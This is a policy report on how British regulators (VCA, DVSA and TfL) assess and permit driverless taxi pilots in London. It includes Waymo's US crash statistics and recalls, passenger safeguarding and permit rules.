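The assessment for the special order covers cyber security, software updates and operational management as well as the car's driving, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles*. For operational management, assessors start with documents such as training materials, maintenance procedures and incident plans. They then visit the site before the service starts to check whether the company follows them.

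### Hackers, staff and control rooms

An attacker who got into a robotaxi company's systems might be able to reach many vehicles at once, so DfT treats the car's security and the company's security separately.

Alongside the assessment of the driving system, VCA checks the car against two existing UN regulations, Regulation 155 on cyber security and Regulation 156 on software updates. It checks that the company has adequate processes for both, and it pays attention to remote services that could put vehicles at risk.

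The operator must complete a detailed self-assessment of its own networks, using a framework from the government's National Cyber Security Centre, and supply evidence for its answers. Officials may ask for a diagram of how data moves between the vehicle and the control room. DfT expects more detail from operators that have more cars or more influence over how those cars drive.

Staff are a risk too. DVSA looks at how the operator guards against insiders who might misuse their access, and the company should assess the risk of every role in its control rooms, depots and customer support centres. An employee who can give a car directions while passengers are inside needs more scrutiny than one who cleans it. Relevant evidence includes:

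- training, working hours and plans for managing fatigue
- medical checks by a UK-registered doctor, for roles where health affects safety
- policies on drugs, alcohol and working from home
- a valid UK driving licence, where the role calls for one.

In its guidance, DfT says only that companies "should consider" criminal record checks for people in operational roles, but it keeps the option of setting stricter requirements for remote operators in high-risk jobs. Permit holders face a firmer rule for staff who may deal with vulnerable passengers.

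Control rooms need physical protection. DfT's list includes restricted locations, electronic logs of who enters secure areas, alarms, and escorts for visitors and cleaners. Cameras must be good enough to identify a person correctly. The company also needs a plan for fires, bad weather and power cuts, including how to shut the service down safely. Applicants must describe where they will carry out remote operations, but DfT does not say this has to be in Britain.

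### Changes after approval

Robotaxi companies update their software often, so the car that VCA tested may soon differ from the one on the road. DfT therefore sets conditions in the special order that require the company to notify VCA before making certain hardware or software changes. Which changes require notice depends on the deployment and on how much the change could affect safety or security. VCA can ask for periodic notices about lesser changes.

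A new sensor or a rewritten braking system would presumably require advance notice, but a new colour scheme for the passenger screen would not. Most updates will be harder to classify. When a company retrains software that learned to drive from examples, a change that improves how it handles roundabouts may also alter how it behaves at junctions.

DfT requires notice of changes to the car, but it does not say that the company must always wait for VCA's agreement or repeat the three assessments. If VCA asks for too little notice, the original test results will gradually stop applying to the car, but asking for too much may lead companies to hold back updates that would make their cars safer. The conditions in the first orders should show how much notice VCA requires.

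### The UN regulation behind the assessment

Britain had no detailed technical standard of its own for self-driving systems when DfT wrote the guidance, so the assessment draws on a draft UN regulation on automated driving systems. The draft informs the parts of the assessment that cover the driving task, the car's interactions with its users, data recording, virtual testing, the safety case and the safety management system. It also informs the list of events that operators will have to report.

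A conventional vehicle regulation might set a maximum stopping distance and fail any car that exceeds it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March 2026 that the draft rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The British pilot scheme has the same basic design.

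In *UN automated driving regulation*, the lawyer Gardner (2026) writes that the UK played an active part in developing the UN rules and that many expect it to align its own system with them. He adds that no single method of testing is enough under these rules, so a manufacturer has to combine simulation, controlled tests and driving on real roads.

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the regulation on 24 June 2026. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but it did not. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice that still calls the text a draft and gives it the number 185. Countries that belong to the underlying 1958 treaty have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, on about 30 January 2027. The Straits Times' *First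 global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027 as the date.

As of December 2026, the regulation is not in force. This does not delay the pilots, because DfT uses the draft to inform its assessments and does not require a formal UN approval. However, DfT's March guidance refers to that month's draft, which UN experts have since changed. Most of the edits concern numbering and punctuation, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) also records amendments on data recording and on fallback, which is what the car does when it can no longer continue normally. A company that built its safety case around the March draft would be wise to check the amendments on both subjects.

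Once in force, the regulation will mainly benefit manufacturers that sell in several countries, because the 1958 treaty provides for members to recognise one another's approvals. Britain will still make its own decision about self-driving. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a vehicle will need type approval to enter the market under the full system, and VCA will also act as the authorisation authority.

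The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports the UN rules, but its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). The same caution applies to a British assessment that uses an earlier draft of the rules.

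### An example: 20 converted electric cars

A hypothetical company wants to run driverless taxis in Camden and Islington. It buys 20 electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es, the model that Uber and Wayve use in London with drivers aboard (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). It fits the cars with sensors and computers. It has designed its system for roads with speed limits of up to 30 mph, by day or night, in rain but not in snow or thick fog.

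The operator first runs a trial in which safety drivers spend several months in the two boroughs collecting evidence under the code of practice. Meanwhile, it discusses its plans with the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA).

Because the cars keep their steering wheels and driver's seats, they can use the current approval routes. The company asks VCA whether multi-stage approval or 20 individual approvals would suit it better. The certificates confirm that the converted cars, including their new equipment, meet the technical requirements for road vehicles. The company can then register the cars, but somebody still has to sit in the driver's seat because nobody has yet decided whether the software can drive.

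For the special order, VCA audits the company, reviews its safety case and tests the cars, and officials inspect the control room. If VCA is satisfied, the order exempts the 20 cars from regulation 107, and its conditions can limit them to the two boroughs and to suitable weather. The order covers only the vehicles it identifies, so the company has to go back to VCA if it buys a 21st car.

The Secretary of State then lists the converted model as self-driving. This brings the cars under the 2018 Act's insurance rules, and the company can update their registration. The listing does not cover unconverted Mach-Es. It also does not mention Camden or Islington, so it would not need to change if the company expanded into Hackney. The company would still need evidence that its system could cope with Hackney's roads, and it would probably need new conditions in its order.

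If heavy snow starts during a taxi's journey, the car has to detect that it was not designed for these conditions and stop somewhere safe. Control room staff can suggest a side street, but they cannot drive the car remotely. If the snow settles, an employee can walk to the car and drive it back to the depot, which is one advantage of keeping the steering wheel.

With these approvals, the company could run its cars empty in the two boroughs or use them to deliver parcels. To sell rides in them with nobody at the wheel, it would also need an APS permit, which requires TfL's consent.

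## Does the evidence show the cars would be safe enough for London?

Before a car can drive in London with nobody at the wheel, its operator must show that it is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Almost all of the public evidence concerns one company, Waymo, and most of it compares driverless cars with average drivers in American cities, which is an easier standard to meet.

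There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash far less often than average drivers on the same kinds of street, and independent researchers agree. The cars probably meet the British standard on the streets they already use, but it is still unclear whether they would meet it in London. The American results provide very little evidence about Wayve or any other company.

### Waymo's record in the United States

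By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or suffers a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
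| Someone suffers any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about three of the most serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

A fair comparison is difficult because companies must report much smaller bumps to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, than people report to the police. Waymo therefore looks mainly at crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. It takes human drivers' crashes from police records and their mileage from the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. For crashes that cause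 any injury, it also adjusts for an official estimate that people don't report 32% of them.

Waymo makes no such allowance for serious crashes, so it may understate its advantage in those crashes. It also cannot adjust for the time of day, and the cities where it operates get little snow.

The overall differences are too large to be luck, but the results for individual cities are less certain. For example, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would average only about two such crashes over the same distance, and would have none about one time in seven by chance.

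Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods it has published in peer-reviewed journals, and it releases the data so that others can repeat the work.

### What independent researchers found

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of them to the police.

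Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The results are weaker for cyclists and pedestrians, the people most at risk on London's streets. Waymo's cars had only three such crashes with cyclists and one with a pedestrian. For cyclists, the true rate could be anything from 62% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. Waymo's larger and more recent dataset shows clear reductions for both groups, but the IIHS sample is too small to confirm them.

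In San Francisco, the densest of the cities, the estimated safety benefit depends heavily on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS figures imply about 76% fewer. Waymo's human benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The two benchmarks cover different periods, but Waymo's also includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busiest districts, whereas the IIHS figure uses police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's choice is reasonable for cars that work mostly in busy districts.

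Injuries fall partly because driverless cars often have nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. This comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include every company. Just over half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, which Jang estimates explains about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. It does not explain why fewer pedestrians and cyclists get hurt.

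Jang also found that driverless cars rarely run into the vehicle in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

Both studies rely on crash descriptions that the companies write. Jang used a language model to sort them, and the model wrongly classed 18% of crashes in which an airbag deployed as too minor to report because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by treating every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable, but they had no safeguard against other omissions.

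### Average drivers and careful drivers

Because average crash rates include careless drivers, Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower rate does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

A crash rate for careful drivers is hard to calculate. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but there is no good record of how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

The cars' safety advantage would be smaller against careful drivers than against average ones. If careful drivers crash half as often as average drivers, the 68% reduction that IIHS found would shrink to 36%, and Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 64%. If careful drivers crash only a third as often, the IIHS reduction would be 4% and Waymo's would be 46%.

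Insurance claims offer a slightly harder test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring fleets that move into new conditions, reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall across 25.3 million miles. It had 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo collaborated with the insurer Swiss Re on that comparison, and the newest-car group may still include careless drivers.

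Fault also matters, because a careful driver can still be hit by someone else. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. That number may be more relevant than the total to a legal standard about the quality of driving.

Waymo also tests whether its software avoids collisions as well as a simulated driver who is sober and looking at the hazard. That benchmark is much closer to the British standard, and DfT's flexible approach would let Waymo submit such evidence. Waymo argues in its safety case that its cars are safe enough, and does not present its crash statistics as proof.

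### Recalls and investigations

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail in specific ways. American regulators have investigated several such failures since 2025, and Waymo has issued a series of recalls. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the car may go.

One fault was that Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus but sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo said it finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025 (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has also been looking into incidents with school buses in Austin.

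Closed roads caused similar problems. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software might let them enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported 13 incidents. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a solution.

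Despite the restriction, Waymo's cars had 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, although nobody was hurt (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned the cars from its freeways, calling their use there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. On 30 November it was still working on a permanent fix.

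Waymo issued another recall the same day over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. In one case, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something then blocked the officer from view, and there was a collision (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Waymo had completed a software update on 6 November. In an earlier 2026 recall, NHTSA recorded that cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it.

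The investigation closest to the British legal question concerns a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel that hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child ran out from behind a double-parked car at drop-off time and had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A human driver might not have been able to stop either, but a careful one would probably have slowed down well before the child appeared.

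Some of these faults matter less in London. British drivers have no general duty to stop for school buses, and a taxi in inner London rarely needs a motorway. But London has plenty of roadworks, and police officers there direct traffic by hand. The failed fixes are the greater concern for VCA, because they show that a company can wrongly believe it has solved a problem.

### Why a small pilot cannot measure serious crashes

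Ministers want the pilots to produce British evidence, but a small fleet cannot show how often its cars would kill or seriously injure someone.

If the hypothetical company's 20 cars in Camden and Islington each drove 40,000 miles a year, they would cover 800,000 miles in total. Waymo's American benchmark of 0.21 serious or fatal crashes per million miles can stand in for a British rate. At that rate, average human drivers would have 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.17 such crashes a year over the same distance, or about one every six years.

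If crashes happen independently, a fleet that drove only as well as an average person would have about an 85% chance (e<sup>−0.17</sup>) of finishing its first year without one.

| Cars | Miles a year | Serious crashes expected from average drivers | Chance of none in a year | Crash-free years needed to show the cars are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 million | 0.17 | 85% | 18 |
| 100 | 4 million | 0.84 | 43% | 3.6 |
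| 500 | 20 million | 4.2 | 1.5% | 0.7 |

The last column uses the usual 95% confidence level, which requires about 14.3 million miles without a serious crash. London's true rate may differ from the American rate, but even at twice that rate the 20 cars would average only one serious crash every three years. Comparing the cars with careful drivers would take longer. If careful drivers crash half as often as average ones, every figure in that column doubles.

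A single serious crash would be just as hard to interpret. If 100 cars had one in their first year, their true rate of serious crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 0.006 to 1.4 per million miles, so the cars could be far safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

Minor injuries are more useful because they are more common. On Waymo's figures, average drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over 4 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have about three. A pilot with 100 cars could detect a difference that large within a year if there were a good estimate of human drivers' injury crash rate on the same London streets.

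### Does the American evidence carry over?

The London Assembly Transport Committee took evidence from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there. He questioned the operators' safety claims, which the committee called "bold". The committee also heard that cars had created risks by hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres.

Another company, Cruise, also ran driverless cars in San Francisco. It ended driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars that they considered possibly serious enough to report, but they could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published the mileage they needed. They warn that their results for Waymo may not apply to other companies, or to places where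 Waymo has yet to operate.

Waymo argues that its American record supports its safety process as well as its cars. It uses the same process to assess each new version of its software, and it says good results on the road build confidence that the process will work in new areas too.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies much less between its five cities than the human rate does. Waymo's ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This consistency across such different cities is some evidence that Waymo's software would cope with London too.

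But the same figures are a reason not to apply the 82% reduction to London. If London's average drivers were as safe as those in Phoenix, and Waymo's cars kept their overall rate of 0.67, the reduction would be 66%. Waymo advises against using a national average as a benchmark, because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

London also differs from all five cities in ways that could change how the cars perform. Traffic drives on the left, pedestrians may legally cross most roads wherever they like, and parked cars often leave room for only one vehicle, so drivers have to negotiate who goes first. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) calls the medieval layout "a maze". Good hazard detection should transfer fairly well to such streets, but the ability to judge when an oncoming van driver intends to give way may not.

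The American figures are only partial evidence on the complaint that the cars are hesitant. If Waymo's cars often braked for no good reason, other vehicles should hit them from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit from behind 40% less often than cars driven by humans, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. However, Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stopped suddenly and a cyclist swerved into a van to avoid it, the crash would not count.

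### Results from London

None of these crash studies includes driving in London. Waymo's published figures cover only its five American cities, and no fully driverless passenger service had launched in London by October 2026, so there is no London crash rate for such a service.

Wayve's paid rides with Uber have a licensed driver aboard, so they cannot show how the cars would perform alone. Reporters have tried the technology, including one from CBS in September 2026 (CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*) and one from the BBC in 2025. Such rides show that the software can handle ordinary traffic, but they are very weak evidence of safety, because even at Waymo's benchmark for average human drivers, a car would travel about 265,000 miles between injury crashes.

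Trials with safety drivers could provide much better evidence if companies published their London mileage and every time the driver took over. Because a cautious safety driver will sometimes intervene when the software would have coped, companies would also need to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention, and let someone outside the company check the result.

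## What must an operator show to get a permit to carry passengers?

To get an APS permit, a company must satisfy DVSA that it is trustworthy, has enough money and can look after passengers with no driver in the car. The UK government tells local authorities that the permit scheme "will not assess a vehicle's capability to drive itself". VCA makes that assessment.

The two assessments are linked, however. For a service without a safety driver, the Department for Transport also requires that the Secretary of State has listed the car as self-driving, although section 82 of the 2024 Act does not. If VCA is not satisfied with the software, the company cannot get a driverless permit, however good its customer service is. The agencies can carry out their assessments at the same time, and a company that runs both the cars and the passenger service has to submit shared evidence only once.

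The government set out how to apply for a permit and how DVSA should decide in non-statutory guidance rather than in the Permit Regulations, according to *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from DfT's policy team to the London Assembly. DfT can therefore change its requirements after the first few applications without going back to Parliament, but companies are less certain what will satisfy DVSA.

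Connick also explains that a national agency decides on permits because the Law Commissions found that the existing licence categories suit driverless vehicles poorly. A car club supplies a car and a private hire firm supplies a car with a driver, but that difference largely disappears once the club's car can drive itself.

### The company and its plans

The applicant must be "of good repute". DVSA may look at the applicant's experience of running passenger services in Britain or elsewhere, any criminal convictions, and whether an authority has ever changed, suspended or withdrawn its licences. Because a company's record abroad can count, DVSA could reasonably ask Waymo, for example, about its American recalls.

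The operator must also be of good financial standing, both before the service starts and for as long as the permit lasts. As evidence, DfT suggests full accounts, a certified bank balance or a financial guarantee, but it does not set a minimum sum. The documents must be in the applicant's own name, so a British subsidiary could not rely on its American parent's accounts, although the parent could presumably provide a guarantee.

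Most of the application consists of plans.

| Plan | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Operational plan | The area, vehicles and insurance; control centres and depots, with any planning permission; information for passengers; accessibility; staff training; complaints; how the service fits local transport |
| Deployment safety plan | Safeguarding; remote or in-person help; evacuation; disruptive people; what happens if the service fails; contractors |
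| Incident management plan | How emergency crews get into the car and stop it moving; how passengers reach their destination; how the company investigates causes and learns from them |

If a taxi breaks down with a passenger inside, a depot sends somebody to collect the car under the operational plan. The safety plan covers how control room staff talk to the passenger and help her get out safely. The incident plan covers how she gets home and how the company finds out what went wrong. DVSA reads the documents first, then visits the company's operations and inspects the cars before the service starts.

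The company must display contact details for complaints in and on the car, acknowledge complaints promptly and respond within a reasonable time. DfT does not specify how many days this means, although people who responded to its consultation wanted clear deadlines.

The permit holder is responsible for the whole robotaxi service, even if other companies take the bookings, supply the software or clean the cars. It must therefore describe its contracts with these companies and explain how it will monitor them. DVSA may check that a contractor is suitable, and replacing one may require a change to the permit.

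The applicant must also show that it can collect, store and dispose of data securely. One named person must sign off what the company discloses to DVSA. That person can be an outside contractor, but only with a written contract and enough authority to do the job. Cabin video and journey records are sensitive, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, treats automated vehicles as an example of high-risk processing. DfT strongly advises companies to consider their duty to assess the effect on privacy. Companies should also check the rules on international transfers if personal data will leave the UK.

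### Protecting passengers when there is no driver

Taxi drivers sometimes protect their passengers. A professional body responding to the 2025 consultation called them valuable in spotting and disrupting exploitation, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). Many councils train drivers to recognise its signs. Other respondents worried about strangers climbing into an occupied car, people attacking a car from outside, sexual assault, and gangs using driverless taxis to move children who carry drugs.

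The Department for Transport requires operators to give passengers safety information on board and a way to get remote help. Operators must also have safeguards inside the cabin, such as CCTV or another form of monitoring. Other protections are optional. An application "could include" measures such as a panic button, remote monitoring of the car and staff training.

DfT does not require anyone to watch the cabin live. Footage that staff view the next day may help convict an attacker, but it is too late to stop the assault. One emergency services representative wanted live video sent to a control room, while other respondents worried about how cabin cameras would affect privacy. A company could compromise by recording every journey and opening the live feed only when a passenger asks for help, but this would not protect someone who was asleep or too frightened to press a button.

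DfT also sets no minimum age for travelling alone, but the applicant has to explain its own limits and safeguards for children. Respondents wanted each company to publish a clear policy, and some asked about child seats. A written age limit would not be enough, because a 12-year-old could order a taxi on a parent's phone. The company needs some way to notice who has got in, and has to decide what staff should do next. Ordering the child out at the roadside could be more dangerous than finishing the journey.

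Under section 87 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every permit must require its holder to publish reports on the service, including the steps it takes to safeguard passengers. The government suggested an annual report listing safety incidents and complaints by category, along with the number of cars, miles and journeys. If companies publish all of this, outsiders can start calculating crash rates for driverless taxis in London.

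### Criminal record checks

Most respondents wanted staff in the cars to have the same criminal record checks as taxi drivers. According to the Department for Transport, 131 of 140 people (94%) agreed for safety drivers and 122 of 139 (88%) for passenger assistants, who would help passengers but not drive. Support for equivalent medical standards was 89% for safety drivers and 76% for assistants. The government replied that it would not let the permit scheme become "a loophole in safeguarding requirements", but its rules vary by job.

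| Role | Check during the pilot period |
|---|---|
| Safety driver in a taxi-like service | Must hold a taxi or private hire driver's licence, which brings an enhanced criminal record check and a medical assessment |
| Passenger assistant in the car | The government is exploring whether to allow more than a basic check |
| Remote staff with no in-person contact | A basic check is reasonable at first, if the company shows how it will safeguard passengers |

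An enhanced check can include relevant information from police files as well as convictions. Only people in certain jobs are eligible for one, and working as a safety driver is not enough by itself. The government therefore requires safety drivers to hold a taxi or private hire licence, which makes them eligible, while it considers changing the rules. Licence holders are also covered by a national register that records when licensing authorities have refused, suspended or revoked a driver's licence. The licence can come from any area, so a safety driver in London would not need one from TfL.

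This arrangement does little for a pilot, because a pilot has no safety drivers. Mostly remote staff will deal with its passengers, and the government accepts a basic check for them to begin with, pointing out that bus drivers and private hire booking staff have the same level of check. One private hire operator argued that full checks for all customer service staff would be disproportionate. Companies also normally record and monitor remote conversations. The plan is weaker on assistants who ride in the car. They may be alone with a vulnerable passenger, as a taxi driver would be, but the government had not settled their level of check when it published its response in April 2026.

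### Whom DVSA must consult

Before it grants a permit, DVSA must consult any traffic authorities and emergency services that it considers likely to be substantially affected. The traffic authorities, which manage roads, include TfL and the boroughs in London, and National Highways would be involved if a service used motorways. DVSA must consult TfL as a traffic authority and also get its consent as the taxi licensing authority.

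If the hypothetical company with 20 cars in Camden and Islington applied, DVSA would probably consult TfL, both boroughs, the Metropolitan Police, the London Fire Brigade and the London Ambulance Service. The UK government plans to consult police forces in a consistent, structured way to support "a national assessment of policing implications" before DVSA grants any permit. It does not say who will write the assessment or whether they will publish it.

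In 2025, emergency services asked how a driverless car would react to blue lights or a temporary barrier, how they could stop or redirect it, and whether cars that lost their mobile signal would block the road to a major incident. One representative wanted to make early talks between companies and emergency services compulsory, with formal risk assessments and written plans to reduce the risks. The government only encourages such talks, although applicants must describe any they have held. Companies still have a reason to hold them, because DVSA may delay or refuse a permit if a consultee raises a problem that the company has not dealt with.

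DVSA can also turn a consultee's answer into a permit condition. For example, if the fire brigade said that cars waiting for passengers on a particular street would block the exit from a fire station, DVSA could ban the company from stopping there. If the police were worried about reaching the control room at night, DVSA could require a phone line staffed 24 hours a day.

None of these consultees has a veto, and the Act sets no deadline for their replies. DVSA would be wise to consult them before it asks for TfL's consent, because the UK government says DVSA's work after consent will not change the service that the authority agreed to. A late objection from the fire brigade could therefore be hard to resolve if the only solution were to change the pick-up area.

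### Permit length, renewal, fees and reviews

The government consulted in 2025 on a draft of the permit rules, *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026). Of the 169 responses, 84 came from individuals, 25 from local authorities, and nine each from the self-driving industry, from insurers, and from taxi, private hire and bus operators. Non-profit organisations sent eight, emergency services seven, legal respondents six, other companies six, interest groups four and trade unions two. People chose whether to take part, so the results are a poor guide to public opinion.

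| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum permit length of five years | 71 | 49 | 16 |
| Shorter permits at first | 86 | 39 | 12 |
| Renewal requests from six to two months before expiry | 77 | 30 | 23 |
| Permit stays valid if the renewal decision is late | 62 | 49 | 20 |
| No application fee for now | 51 | 58 | 18 |
| An application fee after the full Act is in force | 75 | 25 | 22 |
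| Internal review of DVSA's decisions | 74 | 28 | 18 |

By law, a permit can last up to five years, the same maximum as for a private hire operator's licence. Most objectors wanted permits of up to a year because the technology changes so quickly, but one private hire operator argued that permits need not expire at all, since water and energy licences often do not. The Department for Transport kept the five-year limit to give companies some certainty about their investment while still letting regulators raise standards at renewal.

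During the pilots, permits will last only about 12 to 18 months. The government reports that 86 of 137 people (63%) supported shorter first permits, although its summary gives about 66%. The shorter period is DVSA's practice, not a legal limit, so ministers would not need new regulations to lengthen it.

A permit holder can apply to renew between six and two months before the permit expires. If DVSA has not decided by the expiry date, the permit remains valid until it does, but never beyond five years in total. This prevents passengers from losing a service because a decision is late. Some private hire operators and local authorities objected that ordinary taxi and private hire licences do not continue in this way, and others feared that companies would deliberately cause delays. The government replied that DVSA could refuse to renew, or act against the existing permit, if a company behaved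 in bad faith.

Applying for a permit is free for now, although more people opposed this than supported it. Twelve of the 17 local authorities that answered were against it, mainly because they will get no extra money for deciding whether to consent. A trade journal for taxi and private hire firms called it unfair that multinational companies would pay nothing while competing with businesses that pay for their licences.

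The government answered that it does not yet know what the scheme costs to run, and that it plans to find out during the pilots and then consult on a fee. This is a good reason not to set a permanent fee yet, but it does not address the complaint about unfair competition, which depends on whether the pilots stay small. A later fee might not help TfL or the councils either, because section 89 of the Act says ministers may base the fees for granting, keeping or renewing a permit on the national authority's costs, and does not mention local costs.

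A company has 28 days to ask for an internal review if DVSA refuses a permit or a renewal, imposes a condition, or sets a permit area or duration that the company disagrees with. DVSA must acknowledge the request within 14 days and say when it expects to finish, but it has no fixed deadline for giving the result. A company cannot use this process to challenge TfL's refusal of consent.

Several companies objected that DVSA would be reviewing its own decisions. Taxi and private hire firms can appeal to a magistrates' court, and the Law Commissions had recommended a tribunal for driverless services. The Department for Transport considers an internal review proportionate for early deployments and will reconsider this after the pilots. The companies have a point, especially with permits this short. If a review of a restrictive condition took four months, a company with a 12-month permit would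 have used up a third of it before getting a decision.

### A 15-month permit granted in January 2027

If DVSA grants the Camden and Islington company a 15-month permit from 15 January 2027, the permit would last until 14 April 2028. The rest of the 2024 Act is due to come into force between July and December 2027, so the company would start under the pilot rules and finish under the permanent ones.

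The permit itself should survive the change, because it comes from Part 5 of the Act, which is already in force. But the company would need more than a permit:

- The car would need authorisation in place of its listing, and an authorised self-driving entity.
- The company, or a partner, would need a licence as a no-user-in-charge operator.
- DVSA would gain the power to fine the company for breaching its permit, and it might charge for renewal.

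The main danger is a gap between the old system and the new one. If ministers abolished the list on 1 October 2027, before the car was authorised, the company's permit would remain valid for another six months, but it might have no car it could lawfully run without a driver. Ministers could avoid this with transitional rules that treat listed cars as authorised for a time. Parliament has already done something similar for the restrictions on advertising.

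Section 82 allows DVSA to grant a permit to exempt a service from taxi, private hire and bus law, to meet a future condition of operator licensing, or for both purposes. An operator should ask for both if DVSA will agree, because a permit granted only for the exemption might not satisfy the licensing rules later.

The length of the permit determines how much the company would know about the new system when it applied to renew.

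| Permit from 15 January 2027 | Last day | Period for renewal requests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 January 2028 | 14 July to 14 November 2027 |
| 15 months | 14 April 2028 | 14 October 2027 to 14 February 2028 |
| 18 months | 14 July 2028 | 14 January to 14 May 2028 |

With a 12-month permit, the company might have to apply before the new rules started. A 15-month permit would let it wait until January 2028, when the rules should be in force, and still apply on time. If DVSA had not decided by 14 April, the company could keep operating under the old permit. But if the company missed the February deadline, it would need a new permit, and DVSA would have only two months to assess the application, including up to six weeks for TfL to decide on consent.

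## Can Transport for London stop a driverless taxi service?

TfL can stop a driverless taxi service, but only before it starts or when the operator wants to expand it. If TfL refuses consent and gives written reasons, the application for an APS permit ends. Once a company has its permit, TfL cannot add conditions to it, suspend the service or make DVSA withdraw the permit.

The London Assembly's Transport Committee and the Mayor want TfL to have more control, while the government and the industry prefer a single national regulator.

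### How consent works

Section 85 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains the rule, which applies to any service that would need a taxi or private hire licence if a person were driving the car. Section 86 gives TfL the same power, with the same time limit, over services in London that resemble buses.

A company needs consent from every licensing authority in whose area it would carry passengers. TfL is the only such authority in Greater London, so the boroughs have no veto. If the hypothetical company in Camden and Islington wanted to take passengers to Watford, just outside London, it would need Watford council's consent too. It could send empty cars to a depot in Watford without that consent, because the Act requires consent only for areas where passengers travel.

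The procedure is short:

1. When DVSA is content that an application can proceed, it sends TfL a written request for consent.
2. TfL has six weeks to answer, and the day of the request counts as the first day.
3. TfL answers yes or no. If the answer is no, it must give written reasons.
4. If TfL consents, DVSA finishes its assessment and may still refuse the permit on other grounds.
5. If TfL refuses and gives reasons, DVSA cannot grant the permit and the application ends.
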